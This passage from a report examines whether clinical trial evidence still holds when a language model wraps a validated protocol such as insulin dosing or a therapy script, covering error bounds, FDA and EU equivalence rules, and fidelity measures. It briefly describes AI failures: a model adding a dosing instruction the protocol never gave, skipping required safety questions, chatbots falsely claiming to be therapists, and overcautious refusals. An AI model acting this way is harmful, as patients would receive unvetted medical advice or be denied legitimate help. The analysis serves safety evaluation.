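Even this table does not give exactly one output for each input, because it lists 130 twice and gives a range for the cut. A clinician has to settle both points before anyone can code it. We assume that the bands apply to the three-day average.

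The patient takes 20 units and has had three readings of 118, so the correct action is no change. If the system records today's reading as 218, the average rises to 151 and the dose goes up to 22. If the protocol used only the latest reading, the same error would raise the dose to 26. Recording 118 as 128 would not change the dose, because the average stays in the same band. The true chance of a wrong action is therefore often lower than the bound.

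A misreading's size is a poor guide to its danger. Suppose today's reading is 78 and the system records 98. Because of that 20-point error, the protocol leaves the dose unchanged when it should cut it by 2–4 units, and a patient whose glucose is already running low stays on too much insulin.

The choice of *f* limits how much damage one error can do. The American Diabetes Association's 2025 chart, *Intensifying Injectable Therapy in Type 2* (2024), gives the example of raising the dose by 2 units every three days until glucose reaches the target. Under that rule, a false glucose value of 218 or 400 would add the same 2 units.

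Reading the number back to the patient also helps. If she said 118, the message "I have 218 for this morning. Is that right?" gives her a chance to correct it. This helps less when the patient typed the wrong number herself, as with the weight in pounds. If nine patients in ten notice the mistake, the chance that a misreading reaches the dosing rule falls by a factor of ten.

### Where the bound fails

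If the model is allowed to reword the output of *f*, it can give the patient a wrong instruction even if it reads every message perfectly. For example, *f* may return "stay at 20 units" and the model may write, "Stay at 20, and add two if you're over 130 tomorrow." The added instruction resembles a row of the dosing table, but *f* never gave it, and it tells the patient to act on a single reading. The bound does not account for this error, because it puts the chance of a wrong action at zero whenever the chance of misreading is zero.

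The bound therefore needs more terms:

P(wrong action) ≤ P(misreading) + P(distortion) + P(skipping)

Distortion means the reply conveys something other than what *f* returned, and skipping means the system replies without running *f*. Suppose the chances of misreading, distortion and skipping are 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The chance of at least one of these errors is then at most 6.5%, and halving the misreading rate lowers that ceiling only to 6.25%.

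The extra terms are also harder to measure. Testing for misreading means comparing a field with a label, but testing for distortion requires someone to judge whether free text conveys the same instruction, and clinicians will sometimes disagree. For an open question there may be nothing to compare, because the question has no structured input *x* and the protocol has no answer *f*(*x*). The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether the model's advice on, for example, a bedtime snack is good.

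Letting the model handle routing breaks the argument in another way, because the model then replaces part of *f* itself. It can read the message correctly and still choose the wrong branch.

Developers can restore some of the limits on the system's behavior by taking decisions away from the model. The app can display the dose in a fixed sentence that the model cannot edit, although the text around it may still contradict it. Code can store the list of permitted next steps and block any others. When the model cannot classify a message, the system can give a fixed reply or call a nurse.

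### Script-based dialogue planning

The AI therapist that Wasenmüller and colleagues built from a stress-management chatbot combines routing with free writing. At every turn the system goes through up to three steps:

1. **Assess.** Has the therapist completed the current section of the script?
2. **Dispatch.** If so, which section comes next under the script's rules?
3. **Reply.** Write a message to the patient, using the instructions for the current section.

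In one printed dialogue, a simulated patient called Nancy says she has no questions. The assessment step marks the introduction complete, the dispatch step supplies the instructions for section 2, and the reply step produces a question about how she is feeling.

Wasenmüller and colleagues tried two versions, with 50 simulated conversations each. In one, a single model did all three jobs in one output, with its assessments hidden from the patient. In the other, each job had a separate model call. A stronger model judged whether each section was really complete and whether the conversation still made sense after a switch.

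| | One model | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Section really was complete when the system moved on | 45.5% | 35.7% |
| First message after the switch made sense | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| Next section was one that the script allowed | 86.8% | 94.2% |

Wasenmüller and colleagues read the cases in the first row and found no clear failures, mostly small departures to answer the patient or keep the conversation fluent. They are not neutral, since the first author co-founded Aury, which develops a mental health chatbot, and the other two advise it. Some of the departures would matter in a different protocol. One complaint was that the therapist suggested exercises without waiting for the patient to confirm its summary of the problem. In an insulin protocol, skipping that confirmation would remove the main defence against a misheard number.

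At nearly six switches per conversation, the last row works out to about 0.8 forbidden moves per conversation for the single model and 0.3 for the three. More than 80% of these moves went straight from choosing an exercise to the goodbye, nearly always because the simulated patient disliked all the exercises or wanted to stop. A human therapist would probably have let the patient go too, but a patient who leaves this way does no exercise, so trial evidence for the exercises cannot apply to her. In the tested version, the transition rules were only instructions to a model. The sensible fix is to add this exit to the script and use code to block any move the script doesn't list.

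Unlike simply pasting in a protocol, this design records which section was active at each turn, so a clinician can audit the path the conversation took. That record is only as reliable as the assessment step, and the judge disputed more than half of those assessments. The script was also a demonstration rather than a treatment manual.

### A rule-based agent with a way around its rules

In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a language model to Lilobot, a chatbot that plays a bullied child so that volunteers for a Dutch children's helpline can practise. Its users are trainees, so a bad reply spoils a lesson rather than harming a child. But a health developer could easily copy the architecture.

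Lilobot follows a belief-desire-intention model. Rules keep track of what the virtual child believes (for example, that the trainee can be trusted), what it wants and what it intends to do next. When a trainee types "How does that make you feel?", the software finds the most similar messages among more than 2,000 labelled examples and passes them to the language model. The language model picks the matching intent from a fixed list or returns "unknown". If it finds a match, the rules update the child's beliefs and select a response with four prewritten versions. The original Lilobot sends one of the four at random, while the hybrid has the language model write a new reply in the same style.

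The hybrid is a rewording design until the model returns "unknown". A bypass then has the model write a reply without approved examples to work from, where the rule-based version would use a stock line tied to the child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school". This bypass is the skipping term in the bound, and it handles exactly the messages for which the tested rules have no specific answer.

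Al Owayyed and colleagues asked four coders to rate 24 replies without knowing their source: eight written by humans, eight reworded by the model and eight from the bypass. The generated replies averaged 6.30 out of 7 and the human ones 6.28. This is weaker evidence of equivalence than the averages suggest, because most scores were near the top of the scale, the coders agreed poorly with one another, and the estimated probability that generated replies were no worse, within a negligible margin, was only 70%. The coders were a medical student and three people with a computer science background. They rated whether each reply was coherent and made sense in context, not whether it was safe, so Tessa's advice about calorie deficits might have scored well.

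The coders also helped to test the reading step. The model identified all 14 intents in 12 test messages, while the rule-based version found 12 of them and the median coder found 13. The result is promising, but zero errors in 14 attempts is still consistent with a misreading rate of up to 19%.

### Does a deterministic core preserve the safety case?

Defenders of the deterministic core argue that the clinical decision has not changed, because the same code applies the same dosing table within the same limits and the model only handles the conversation. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, says the main risk is that the model will fail to "extract and route the right facts", not that it will invent a dose. The insulin trial offers some support. The voice group averaged 7.3 automated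 dose adjustments, against 1.6 in usual care, and Nayak and colleagues think frequent adjustment is a main reason for the faster control.

They name adherence to the protocol as the other main reason, and adherence depended on the conversation. The application could adjust doses often because patients kept reporting their data. The 13 who achieved control reported on 54 of 56 days, in a check-in that took about two minutes and gave simple instructions. A language model that turned this check-in into a ten-minute chat might make patients more or less likely to keep reporting, even if the dosing code stayed the same.

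There is some direct evidence that people react differently to the same rules when a model supplies the words. In a second experiment, Al Owayyed and colleagues had 37 people talk to both versions of Lilobot for 15 minutes each. Twenty-six preferred the hybrid, and on average participants rated it more human-like and felt more positive about the virtual child. The bypass may account for part of this. In a health product, a warmer reaction could improve adherence, but it could also lead patients to trust the model's casual remarks as much as the dose, although only the dose has been tested in a trial.

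Patients may also trust a system too little. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a crossover trial in type 1 diabetes in which participants accepted 78.7% of meal doses from an adaptive AI calculator, compared with 93.5% from a standard one. Glucose control was no better with the AI. The two calculators recommended different doses, so participants may have objected to the doses rather than to AI, but either way they did not always inject what the software calculated.

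The most serious objection is that the patient may never hear some of the questions and advice. In *When Patients Cut In*, Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026) simulated follow-up calls after cataract surgery in which the patient interrupts. In one scenario, the patient asks about sensitivity to light, then changes the subject before the agent has finished answering. In all 30 trials, all four language models failed to give the full required advice. Without the interruption, three models never failed and the fourth failed four times. When the patient instead interrupted a question about redness, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 83%, depending on the model and the type of interruption.

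In 35 real calls, the researchers found 27 overlaps during safety-critical parts of the conversation, and only three were competitive ones that abruptly changed the subject. A correct core still doesn't protect against these, because the content was right but the patient didn't receive it. The hazard log needs a separate entry for this failure, with a control outside the model, such as code that records whether each required question and warning played to the end and repeats any that didn't.

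## Finding out whether regulators see the same device

A developer whose language model only fills in a form may think the product is still the one from the trial. Device regulators have their own tests for whether two products count as the same, and companies often cite the result as if it settled whether the old trial's results still apply. The main US test compares a new device with one already on the market, and may not involve a trial of either. EU law also has a test for when a manufacturer may rely on clinical data from another product, which is much closer to the question in a safety case.

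### Substantial equivalence

Most US devices that need review before sale go through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, puts the share at about 98%. The company names a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale, and FDA decides whether the new device is *substantially equivalent* to it. The decision takes up to four steps:

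1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it is not equivalent.
2. Does it have different technological characteristics? If not, it is equivalent.
3. Do the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness? If so, it is not equivalent.
4. Do the data show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate?

Under FDA's guidance on this test, *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a question counts as different if it did not apply to the predicate and points to a significant concern about the new device.

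Suppose the predicate is an insulin calculator with a keypad, and the new device adds a language model that reads the patient's messages. The intended use is the same but the technology is different, so the decision depends on step 3. The company can argue that patients have always mistyped readings, so "Did the right number reach the dosing rule?" is an old question, even if the model adds a new way for the number to be wrong. That argument is reasonable if the model only fills in a form, but weak if it writes freely, because nobody ever had to ask whether a keypad calculator might make up a dose.

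A device that fails at step 3 can still reach the market through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices. FDA then writes requirements for the new type, and later products of that type have to meet them too.

For step 4, FDA can ask for data from a clinical study, but bench tests and usability studies are often enough. The predicate may also have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so the closest predecessor tested in a trial can be several products back.

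### Changes to a device already on sale

Under the regulation that FDA explains in its guidance on changes, a company that already sells a cleared rule-based version needs a new 510(k) if adding a model "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or makes a major change to its intended use.

FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) applies this rule to software. MPO, a trade magazine for device makers, listed two of the questions in the draft guidance's flowchart. One is whether the change creates or requires a new risk control for a situation that could cause significant harm. The other is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functionality or performance tied to the intended use.

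A developer who added a language model to an insulin calculator would probably have to answer yes to both questions. The message "I have 218 for this morning. Is that right?" is a new risk control for a serious hazard, because a misheard reading could lead to an overdose. A more thorough hazard log makes it harder to argue that the change is minor. A company that added open-ended questions and answers to a cleared device, as Tessa's supplier did to its chatbot, would probably need a new submission too, because the device would start giving advice that no reviewer had considered.

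However, the company makes this decision itself. If it concludes that no submission is necessary, it must still document the change, as FDA (2025) reminded UpDoc in its clearance letter. But nobody at FDA checks that conclusion before patients get the new version, so a hospital considering the product can reasonably ask to see the reasoning. A change control plan, which FDA authorises in advance, can also exempt the changes it lists from a new submission.

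### European rules on equivalence and change

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer can base part of its clinical evaluation on data from another device if the two are equivalent. They must be so similar in their technical, biological and clinical characteristics that there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or performance. The technical characteristics explicitly include software algorithms. The clinical ones include the condition, its severity, the patient population and the kind of user. (The biological ones concern materials that touch the body, so they rarely matter for an app.)

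Under MDCG 2020-5, guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, manufacturers compare software by the functional principle of the algorithm, its clinical performance and its intended purpose. They do not have to show that the code is equivalent.

For a form-filling system, the manufacturer could argue that the dosing algorithm works on the same principle as before because its code is unchanged. It would still have to show that putting a language model in front of that code makes no clinically significant difference, which depends mainly on how often the model misreads its input. If the model itself picks the dose or writes advice, the functional principle has changed from looking up a row in a table to predicting text. It is hard to see how the two versions could then count as equivalent, even if they usually agree.

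The manufacturer also needs enough access to the other device's data to justify the claim. A company adding a model to its own tested product has that access, but one building on a protocol from a journal article may have only the article.

The best-known EU guidance on device changes is MDCG 2020-3, revised in 2023. It covers only older devices that remain on sale under the regulation's transitional rules. A device whose design or intended purpose changes significantly loses that permission and must fully comply with the current regulation. Bug fixes and cosmetic changes to the interface do not normally count as significant, but a changed algorithm or a new therapeutic feature can. Some rule-based health apps entered the market in the lowest risk class, with no outside review, so adding a model could lead to their first independent assessment.

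Under 2025 guidance from the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, whether a digital mental health product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose and how much the software does. An app that displays self-help text may not count as one, but an app that interprets what users write and tailors treatment for depression is more likely to. Adding a language model can therefore turn an unregulated product into a medical device, with no earlier device to compare it to.

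British rules still let manufacturers of many software devices declare conformity themselves. For those products, the hospital's DCB0160 assessment may be the only independent check of whether the old evidence applies.

### The Stanford trial in the UpDoc story

UpDoc, the insulin app that FDA cleared in December 2025, shows how much a cleared device can differ from the one tested in a trial. Its founders helped run the trial of the insulin assistant on a smart speaker, and several accounts of the clearance treat that trial as evidence for the app.

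Nayak and colleagues measured, as one primary outcome, how many days it took for a participant's fasting glucose, averaged over three days, to reach the goal. The median was 15 days in the voice group. In the usual care group it was more than 56 days, the full length of follow-up, because fewer than half of the participants reached the goal in that time.

With 16 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise. The difference in the share who achieved control was 56 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21 to 91), and the difference in insulin adherence was 33 points (8 to 57). The researchers also note that glucose got worse in the usual-care group, which could have made the assistant look better than it was.

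Part of the adherence gap may also reflect differences in record-keeping. Participants in usual care had to fill in an online log instead of talking to a speaker, and Nayak and colleagues could not tell a patient who skipped insulin from one who skipped the log. The standard deviation in usual care was 43 points, close to the maximum possible on a scale from 0 to 100, so many participants probably logged either nearly everything or nearly nothing.

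The assistant did not use a language model. The team finished building it in February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out. Their article mentions large language models only as a recent advance that might make later systems more engaging.

UpDoc was founded three months after the trial ended, according to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and one of the trial's researchers, calls the trial's assistant "a research system" and adds that "it wasn't UpDoc at that time", though it used the same model of care.

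### What FDA reviewed

FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator from the company Hygieia. In the documents that FDA published with its letter, UpDoc lists many similarities. Both devices are for adults with type 2 diabetes, both require a prescription, and both calculate the next dose from recent glucose readings under a plan that a clinician sets up. The three products compare as follows:

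| | Stanford assistant | d-Nav | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Speech, on a smart speaker | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, voice, chat or connected device |
| Insulin plans | Once-daily long-acting insulin | Long-acting, mixed and mealtime insulin | Long-acting, mixed and mealtime insulin |
| Symptoms as an input | Protocols for low and high glucose | No | Yes |
| Limit on one dose change | Set in the clinician's protocol | Usually 20% | 20% unless the clinician changes it |
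| Language model | None | None described | Yes, according to the company |

The Stanford trial would cover only part of UpDoc even if the app had no language model. It tested one daily injection of long-acting insulin, but the app also handles mealtime doses. A hospital cannot cite the trial's results to support using UpDoc for mealtime insulin.

UpDoc listed voice and chat among the differences from d-Nav. It also listed a lock that stops the app from giving doses and tells the patient to seek medical attention if the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover. The same kind of refusal protected users of the rule-based Tessa, but UpDoc designed its lock as a safety feature and described it to the regulator.

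According to the company, UpDoc "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only lets patients log whether they have any. That is straightforward with a checkbox. But when a patient says "felt a bit shaky last night", some component has to decide whether this counts as a symptom, and if it wrongly decides that it doesn't, the lock stays open.

In the decision summary, FDA marks clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company's own summary states that "No clinical testing was performed." Both documents instead describe software and cybersecurity work and human factors studies, in which representative patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. FDA concluded that these users could operate the device without errors that would compromise safety. Neither document gives the number of participants or the rate at which the app misrecorded a spoken reading, the figure a form-filling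 safety case depends on most.

Some reports nevertheless connect the trial to the clearance. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) says that evidence from the Stanford trial supported the clearance. *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, by UpDoc investor Oxeon, calls the platform "validated" in the trial. Digital Health Insights credits the trial results to "the technology" in the same paragraph that gives the founding date. UpDoc may have mentioned the trial in its full submission, but neither public summary cites it, and both make clear that clinical data were not part of the case for equivalence.

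### Whether the cleared device contains a language model

In a press release of 25 June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced clearance for the first medical device software "that uses patient-facing large language models". The words "language model" do not appear in FDA's decision summary or in the company's summary. The summaries refer to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and to entering data by voice or chat, which could describe a language model or something like the Alexa assistant.

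Public sources outside FDA provide a little more information. Innolitics cites reports from January 2024 that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. Innolitics also notes that the FDA record identifies no model, version or prompt, and that the June announcement might have been about a later device. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and HLTH both connect the announcement to the December clearance.

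The government's account is hard to reconcile with the company's. After the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none yet enabled by generative AI.

This has at least three possible explanations. The cleared version may have had no language model. It may have had one that only extracts data, which FDA may not count as generative AI. Or the spokesperson may have overlooked UpDoc. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the discussion paper's definition, which covers models that "generate derived synthetic content". A model that only turns speech into form entries arguably falls outside that definition, but one that also writes the replies falls within it. The second explanation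 seems the most natural to us, but the published documents do not settle the question.

It makes sense for a hospital to ask UpDoc in writing which model, if any, was in the version FDA reviewed, and whether that model reads messages, phrases replies, or does both. The answers determine which tests to ask for next.

### What the clearance is worth in a safety case

The clearance allows UpDoc to be sold in the US for adults with type 2 diabetes, under a clinician's treatment plan. In clearing it, FDA accepted the device as substantially equivalent to a keypad-based calculator and found its usability results and software documentation adequate. These findings are useful evidence about how the company develops software.

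The regulator's decision does not establish that UpDoc's patients will reach the right dose in 15 days, because the submission's published evidence includes no patient follow-up to check this. It is also not a ruling that language models raise no different questions of safety, since the public record does not address that question for a language model. Developers of other products should be careful about citing the decision as a precedent. Even by the company's account, UpDoc's doses come from fixed rules. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, describes the design as keeping the AI "on a short leash".

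FDA put UpDoc in a category for drug dose calculators, which falls under a regulation originally written for lung-function calculators. Innolitics observes that this regulation has no detailed list of special requirements, unlike many that came out of De Novo decisions. The category therefore did not require any particular test of the conversation, and a hospital cannot assume that one took place.

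The Stanford trial can still support part of the argument for benefit. The researchers think its results came mainly from frequent dose adjustments and regular reporting. If so, a hospital could count both among UpDoc's patients over eight weeks and check whether their glucose falls. Figures close to those of the trial's voice group would make a similar benefit plausible for long-acting insulin, as Aarons and colleagues describe for other programmes. The hospital would learn little from these figures about rare errors in reading a message.

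### FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, and took comments until 19 October. FDA stresses that the paper is not draft or final guidance, does not communicate what evidence FDA expects in submissions, and leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority for the ideas in it. A developer therefore cannot claim to comply with the paper, but it is still the most detailed public account of what FDA might ask about a wrapped system.

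The FDA discussion paper's most important proposal for a safety case is to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured", not the foundation model by itself (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). A foundation model's high score on a medical exam would be weak evidence about an insulin app built on it, because the app also has instructions, guardrails and dosing code. A trial of the rule-based version is also limited evidence, because that version was configured differently.

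#### Two axes of risk

The paper places each function of a device on a grid. One axis is the function's activity, which ranges from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

A suggestion to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make such advice less directive. Patient-facing functions may also rank higher on the scale of consequences, because patients often cannot check the output.

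The grid gives no obvious credit for a deterministic core. A form-filling insulin app and one in which the model writes everything both tell the patient how much to inject, and a wrong dose is equally dangerous from either. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, arguing that less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. But the probability also depends on how often the output is wrong, which differs between the two designs. A developer who wants credit for the fixed dosing code would have to show in testing that it makes wrong doses less frequent.

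Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper also does not specify how much evidence each region of the grid requires, how the grid maps onto existing device classes, or which generative functions count as devices.

#### Ten things to benchmark

The proposed evaluation borrows from the way physicians qualify, as FDA explains in its press release. Nobody tests a doctor on every possible patient, and nobody can test a generative device on every possible message. FDA would instead look for a set of competencies, beginning with *benchmarking*, which means running large numbers of test cases without real patients. The paper lists ten elements. The right-hand column applies them to the daily insulin check-in from the previous section:

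| Element | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | The patient mentions confusion and sweating halfway through an unrelated answer |
| Staying within scope | The patient begs for a dose for her husband, who has no prescription |
| Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | The reading is inaudible, and the patient insists that the app "knows what it was" |
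| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | The reading falls exactly on the boundary between two rows of the dosing table |
| Gathering and analysing information | Glucose is high, but the patient has skipped three injections |
| Handling quantities | The patient reports "6.5", which is a normal reading in mmol/L and impossible in mg/dL |
| Communicating clearly | A patient with limited literacy has to repeat back "stay at 20 units" |
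| Robustness and reproducibility | The patient gives the same facts in another order, 50 times |
| Performance across groups | Speakers with different accents report the same reading |
| Acting as an agent | The link to the glucose meter fails, and yesterday's reading is still in memory |

An app can fail by being too cautious as well as by not being cautious enough. It would do badly on escalation if it sent every tired patient to the emergency department, and badly on scope if it refused ordinary questions about the protocol.

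The developer would fix the methods and pass marks in advance, and the people who judge the answers would be independent of both the device company and the maker of the foundation model. According to Innolitics, the paper applies this expectation even "when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". A company could not simply build its own judge model, as Lim and colleagues did for simulated consultations, and let it grade the product. The paper also warns that questions in public benchmarks may have been in the model's training data, and that the benchmarks may be too easy or too unlike real patients.

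Lenz argues that this plan is incomplete because pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device is supposed to do, and the paper does not discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary. This is a problem for a general health chatbot. It is a smaller problem for a wrapped system, because the validated protocol already specifies the correct action for most scripted turns. For the glucose reading of 118, the protocol gives 20 units as the right dose, so no panel has to debate it. The problem remains for any open question that the protocol does not cover.

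#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks can miss problems that appear only with real users, so FDA would add some form of *clinical confirmation*. Innolitics lists five, in rising order of rigour and of exposure to patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the developer runs the device on real inputs from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the device runs alongside normal care, and its outputs are recorded but hidden from the people giving it.
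3. **Standardised patients:** trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge how it handled real cases.
5. **A prospective study:** patients use the device under a study protocol, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The paper does not expect a prospective study in every case. For open-ended answers, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a typical clinician. None of the five specifically requires a comparison with the rule-based version, the comparison that would show whether the old trial result still holds.

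An original trial can also provide test data for a new system. Stanford's voice group completed about 800 check-ins. If the researchers kept recordings and had consent to reuse them, a developer could play them to the new system and compare its form entries with the correct ones.

Even with no errors in 800 check-ins, the true error rate could still be nearly 0.4%. At that rate, about 17% of patients would have at least one misreading over 50 check-ins, if errors are independent. The real uncertainty would be larger, because 800 recordings of 16 voices are weak evidence about other accents. FDA asks for advice on sample sizes, and Lenz expects sample size to be one of the harder points to settle.

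If FDA adopted these ideas, the next device like UpDoc would probably need more evidence than UpDoc did. Adjusting insulin ranks high on the grid, yet UpDoc's clearance involved no clinical testing. Its usability studies may have resembled tests with standardised patients, but the published summaries are too short to tell.

#### Less evidence before launch, more after

FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies through the process, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the model in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the agency has offered a similar trade for other devices on paper but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

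The trade suits some hazards better than others. Monitoring would soon show that patients were abandoning a check-in because it took too long, and the company could shorten it. But if the system leaves out a warning about low blood sugar, the company may not find out until a patient is in hospital. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs to show for each hazard that someone would notice the failure before it did serious harm.

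The paper's other main proposal is that a foundation model's developer could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about the model, which device companies could refer to with permission. The companies would still have to prove that their own device is safe, and Covington stresses that they remain responsible for evaluating it.

### Generative devices for mental health

Equivalence is harder to judge for a product like Tessa, where the conversation is the treatment and there is no dose for separate code to calculate. FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices. FDA's questions to the panel centred on a hypothetical prescription product in which a language model gives therapy to adults with major depression.

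Much of the reported concern was about products FDA does not control. According to MedTech Dive, experts worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for support, and William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The committee's advice does not bind FDA, and the agency has not yet turned it into a standard of evidence. Its device centre lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices as "under construction".

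No such device seems to have been authorised since. The spokesperson's statement after August 2026 covered all kinds of generative devices. The company Limbic offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent, but under an FDA pilot that exempts participants from authorisation while they collect data.

A developer in this field also cannot count on UpDoc's route, because the existing US category for computerised behavioural therapy, unlike the one for dose calculators, has special requirements for clinical data. The company must describe a validated model of therapy for the disorder and then validate that model as the device implements it. If the device wraps a tested programme in a language model, the original trial could help with the description. But a trial of fixed text can hardly validate the implementation if the language model writes the therapist's side of the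 conversation.

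## Measuring whether the model keeps to the protocol

A developer can measure protocol fidelity before any patient uses the wrapped system, by checking scripted turns against the protocol. But fidelity has several parts, and a system can do well on one while failing another. Applied to the daily insulin check-in, the usual measures look like this:

| Measure | How to score it | A failure |
|---|---|---|
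| Steps completed | Share of the protocol's sections that reach their proper end | The chat ends before the patient hears her dose |
| Required questions asked | Share of the listed questions that the system asks | It never asks about symptoms of low blood sugar |
| Correct branch taken | Share of decision points where the system makes the prescribed move | The patient reports shakiness, and the system says goodbye |
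| Content omitted | Share of the required content missing from the replies | It leaves out when to call a nurse |
| Content added | Share of the replies' content that is not in the protocol | "Add two if you're over 130 tomorrow" |
| Stability over repeated runs | Share of cases that come out right every time | The same message leads to the symptom question in four runs out of five |
| Drift | Change in the other scores as a conversation gets longer | It asks about symptoms on day 1 but not on day 40 |

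Evaluators have to decide how close a paraphrase must be to count as the required question, since a friendlier wording may drop the request for the number that the protocol needs. An overall percentage also mixes trivial failures with serious ones. A check-in that misses one of 20 required items scores 95% whether the missing item is the goodbye or the question about low blood sugar, so a safety case needs a separate figure for each safety-critical item.

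### High ratings and missing questions

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compared four chatbots that encourage people to be more active. Fifteen research associates with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote the study's script, which has more than 1,800 lines on 26 topics. It draws on cognitive behavioural therapy and on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. In one topic, the chatbot asks users how confident they are of reaching tomorrow's step goal, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then why they chose 7 and not 5.

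The rule-based chatbot followed the script exactly, and the other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The unguided version received only the topic and its definition. The fine-tuned version had further training on the scripted dialogues. The script-prompted version received the script's permitted next steps in its instructions at every turn. Forty-three volunteers talked to all four chatbots and rated each one. The researchers also used software to count how many topics reached a natural conclusion and how many scripted questions the chatbot asked.

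| Chatbot | Topics completed | Scripted questions asked | Empathy (1–5) | Felt like motivational interviewing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 100% | 98.8% | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| Unguided | 85.7% | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| Fine-tuned | 71.4% | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| Script-prompted | 97.6% | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.74 |

The unguided chatbot asked roughly one in eight of the scripted questions. Participants still found it significantly more empathetic than the rule-based chatbot, and rated the two equally on how well they delivered motivational interviewing. Users who have never seen the script cannot notice that a question is missing, so satisfaction scores cannot replace checking transcripts.

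Counting completed topics is not enough either. If a supplier reported only that count and the empathy score, the unguided chatbot would look slightly better than the fine-tuned one, even though the fine-tuned one asked more than five times as many of the scripted questions.

The comparison is a little unfair to the unguided model, because nobody gave it the questions. Its 12.6% is roughly how often a capable model happens to ask what the experts would have asked. The unguided model may have given good counselling, but a trial of the script would not be evidence that it did.

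The script-prompted version is encouraging because it stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the rule-based chatbot on both measures and had the highest empathy score. Sun and colleagues conclude that models aligned with a script outperform the alternatives, but their results support this much more strongly for prompting than for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned chatbot was significantly better than the rule-based one only on empathy. The researchers suspect that it coped badly when participants asked questions outside the script, which they were free to do.

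In a second study, 21 people used chatbots for ten days, spending five days with the rule-based version and five days with a language model. For some, the language model was the script-prompted version. For the others, it had a looser design, in which the model first selects whether to ask a question, reflect back what the user said or give advice. It then paraphrases an expert's question or advice, or writes a reflection freely. The looser design needs only 704 of the 1,876 scripted lines.

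Ratings of the two language-model versions did not differ significantly, and Sun and colleagues call their effectiveness comparable. But with about ten people per version, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also doesn't report how many of the scripted questions the models asked, and the first study showed that ratings are a poor guide to this. In a separate check on counselling transcripts, even a model fine-tuned to choose the next strategy matched the human labels only 63.6% of the time on one dataset and 47.2% on another. The researchers argue that several strategies may suit the same moment, which is reasonable for counselling, but an insulin protocol usually has one correct next step.

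### The right referral by the wrong pathway

*CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested branching more directly. The system turns a written clinical guideline into a decision tree and has a language model work through it. A simple node asks one question, such as whether the patient has a thunderclap headache, and a yes sends the patient to the emergency department. Other nodes need a count, such as at least two of three migraine features. The model answers each question separately, and the system records every answer so a clinician can trace the path.

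A language model also built the trees. It sometimes miscounted how many criteria a diagnosis needs, and it handled time limits loosely, so the researchers checked every tree by hand. This check matters because a mistake in a tree affects every patient who reaches that node. The fidelity test could not have caught such a mistake, since the researchers generated its test cases from the same trees.

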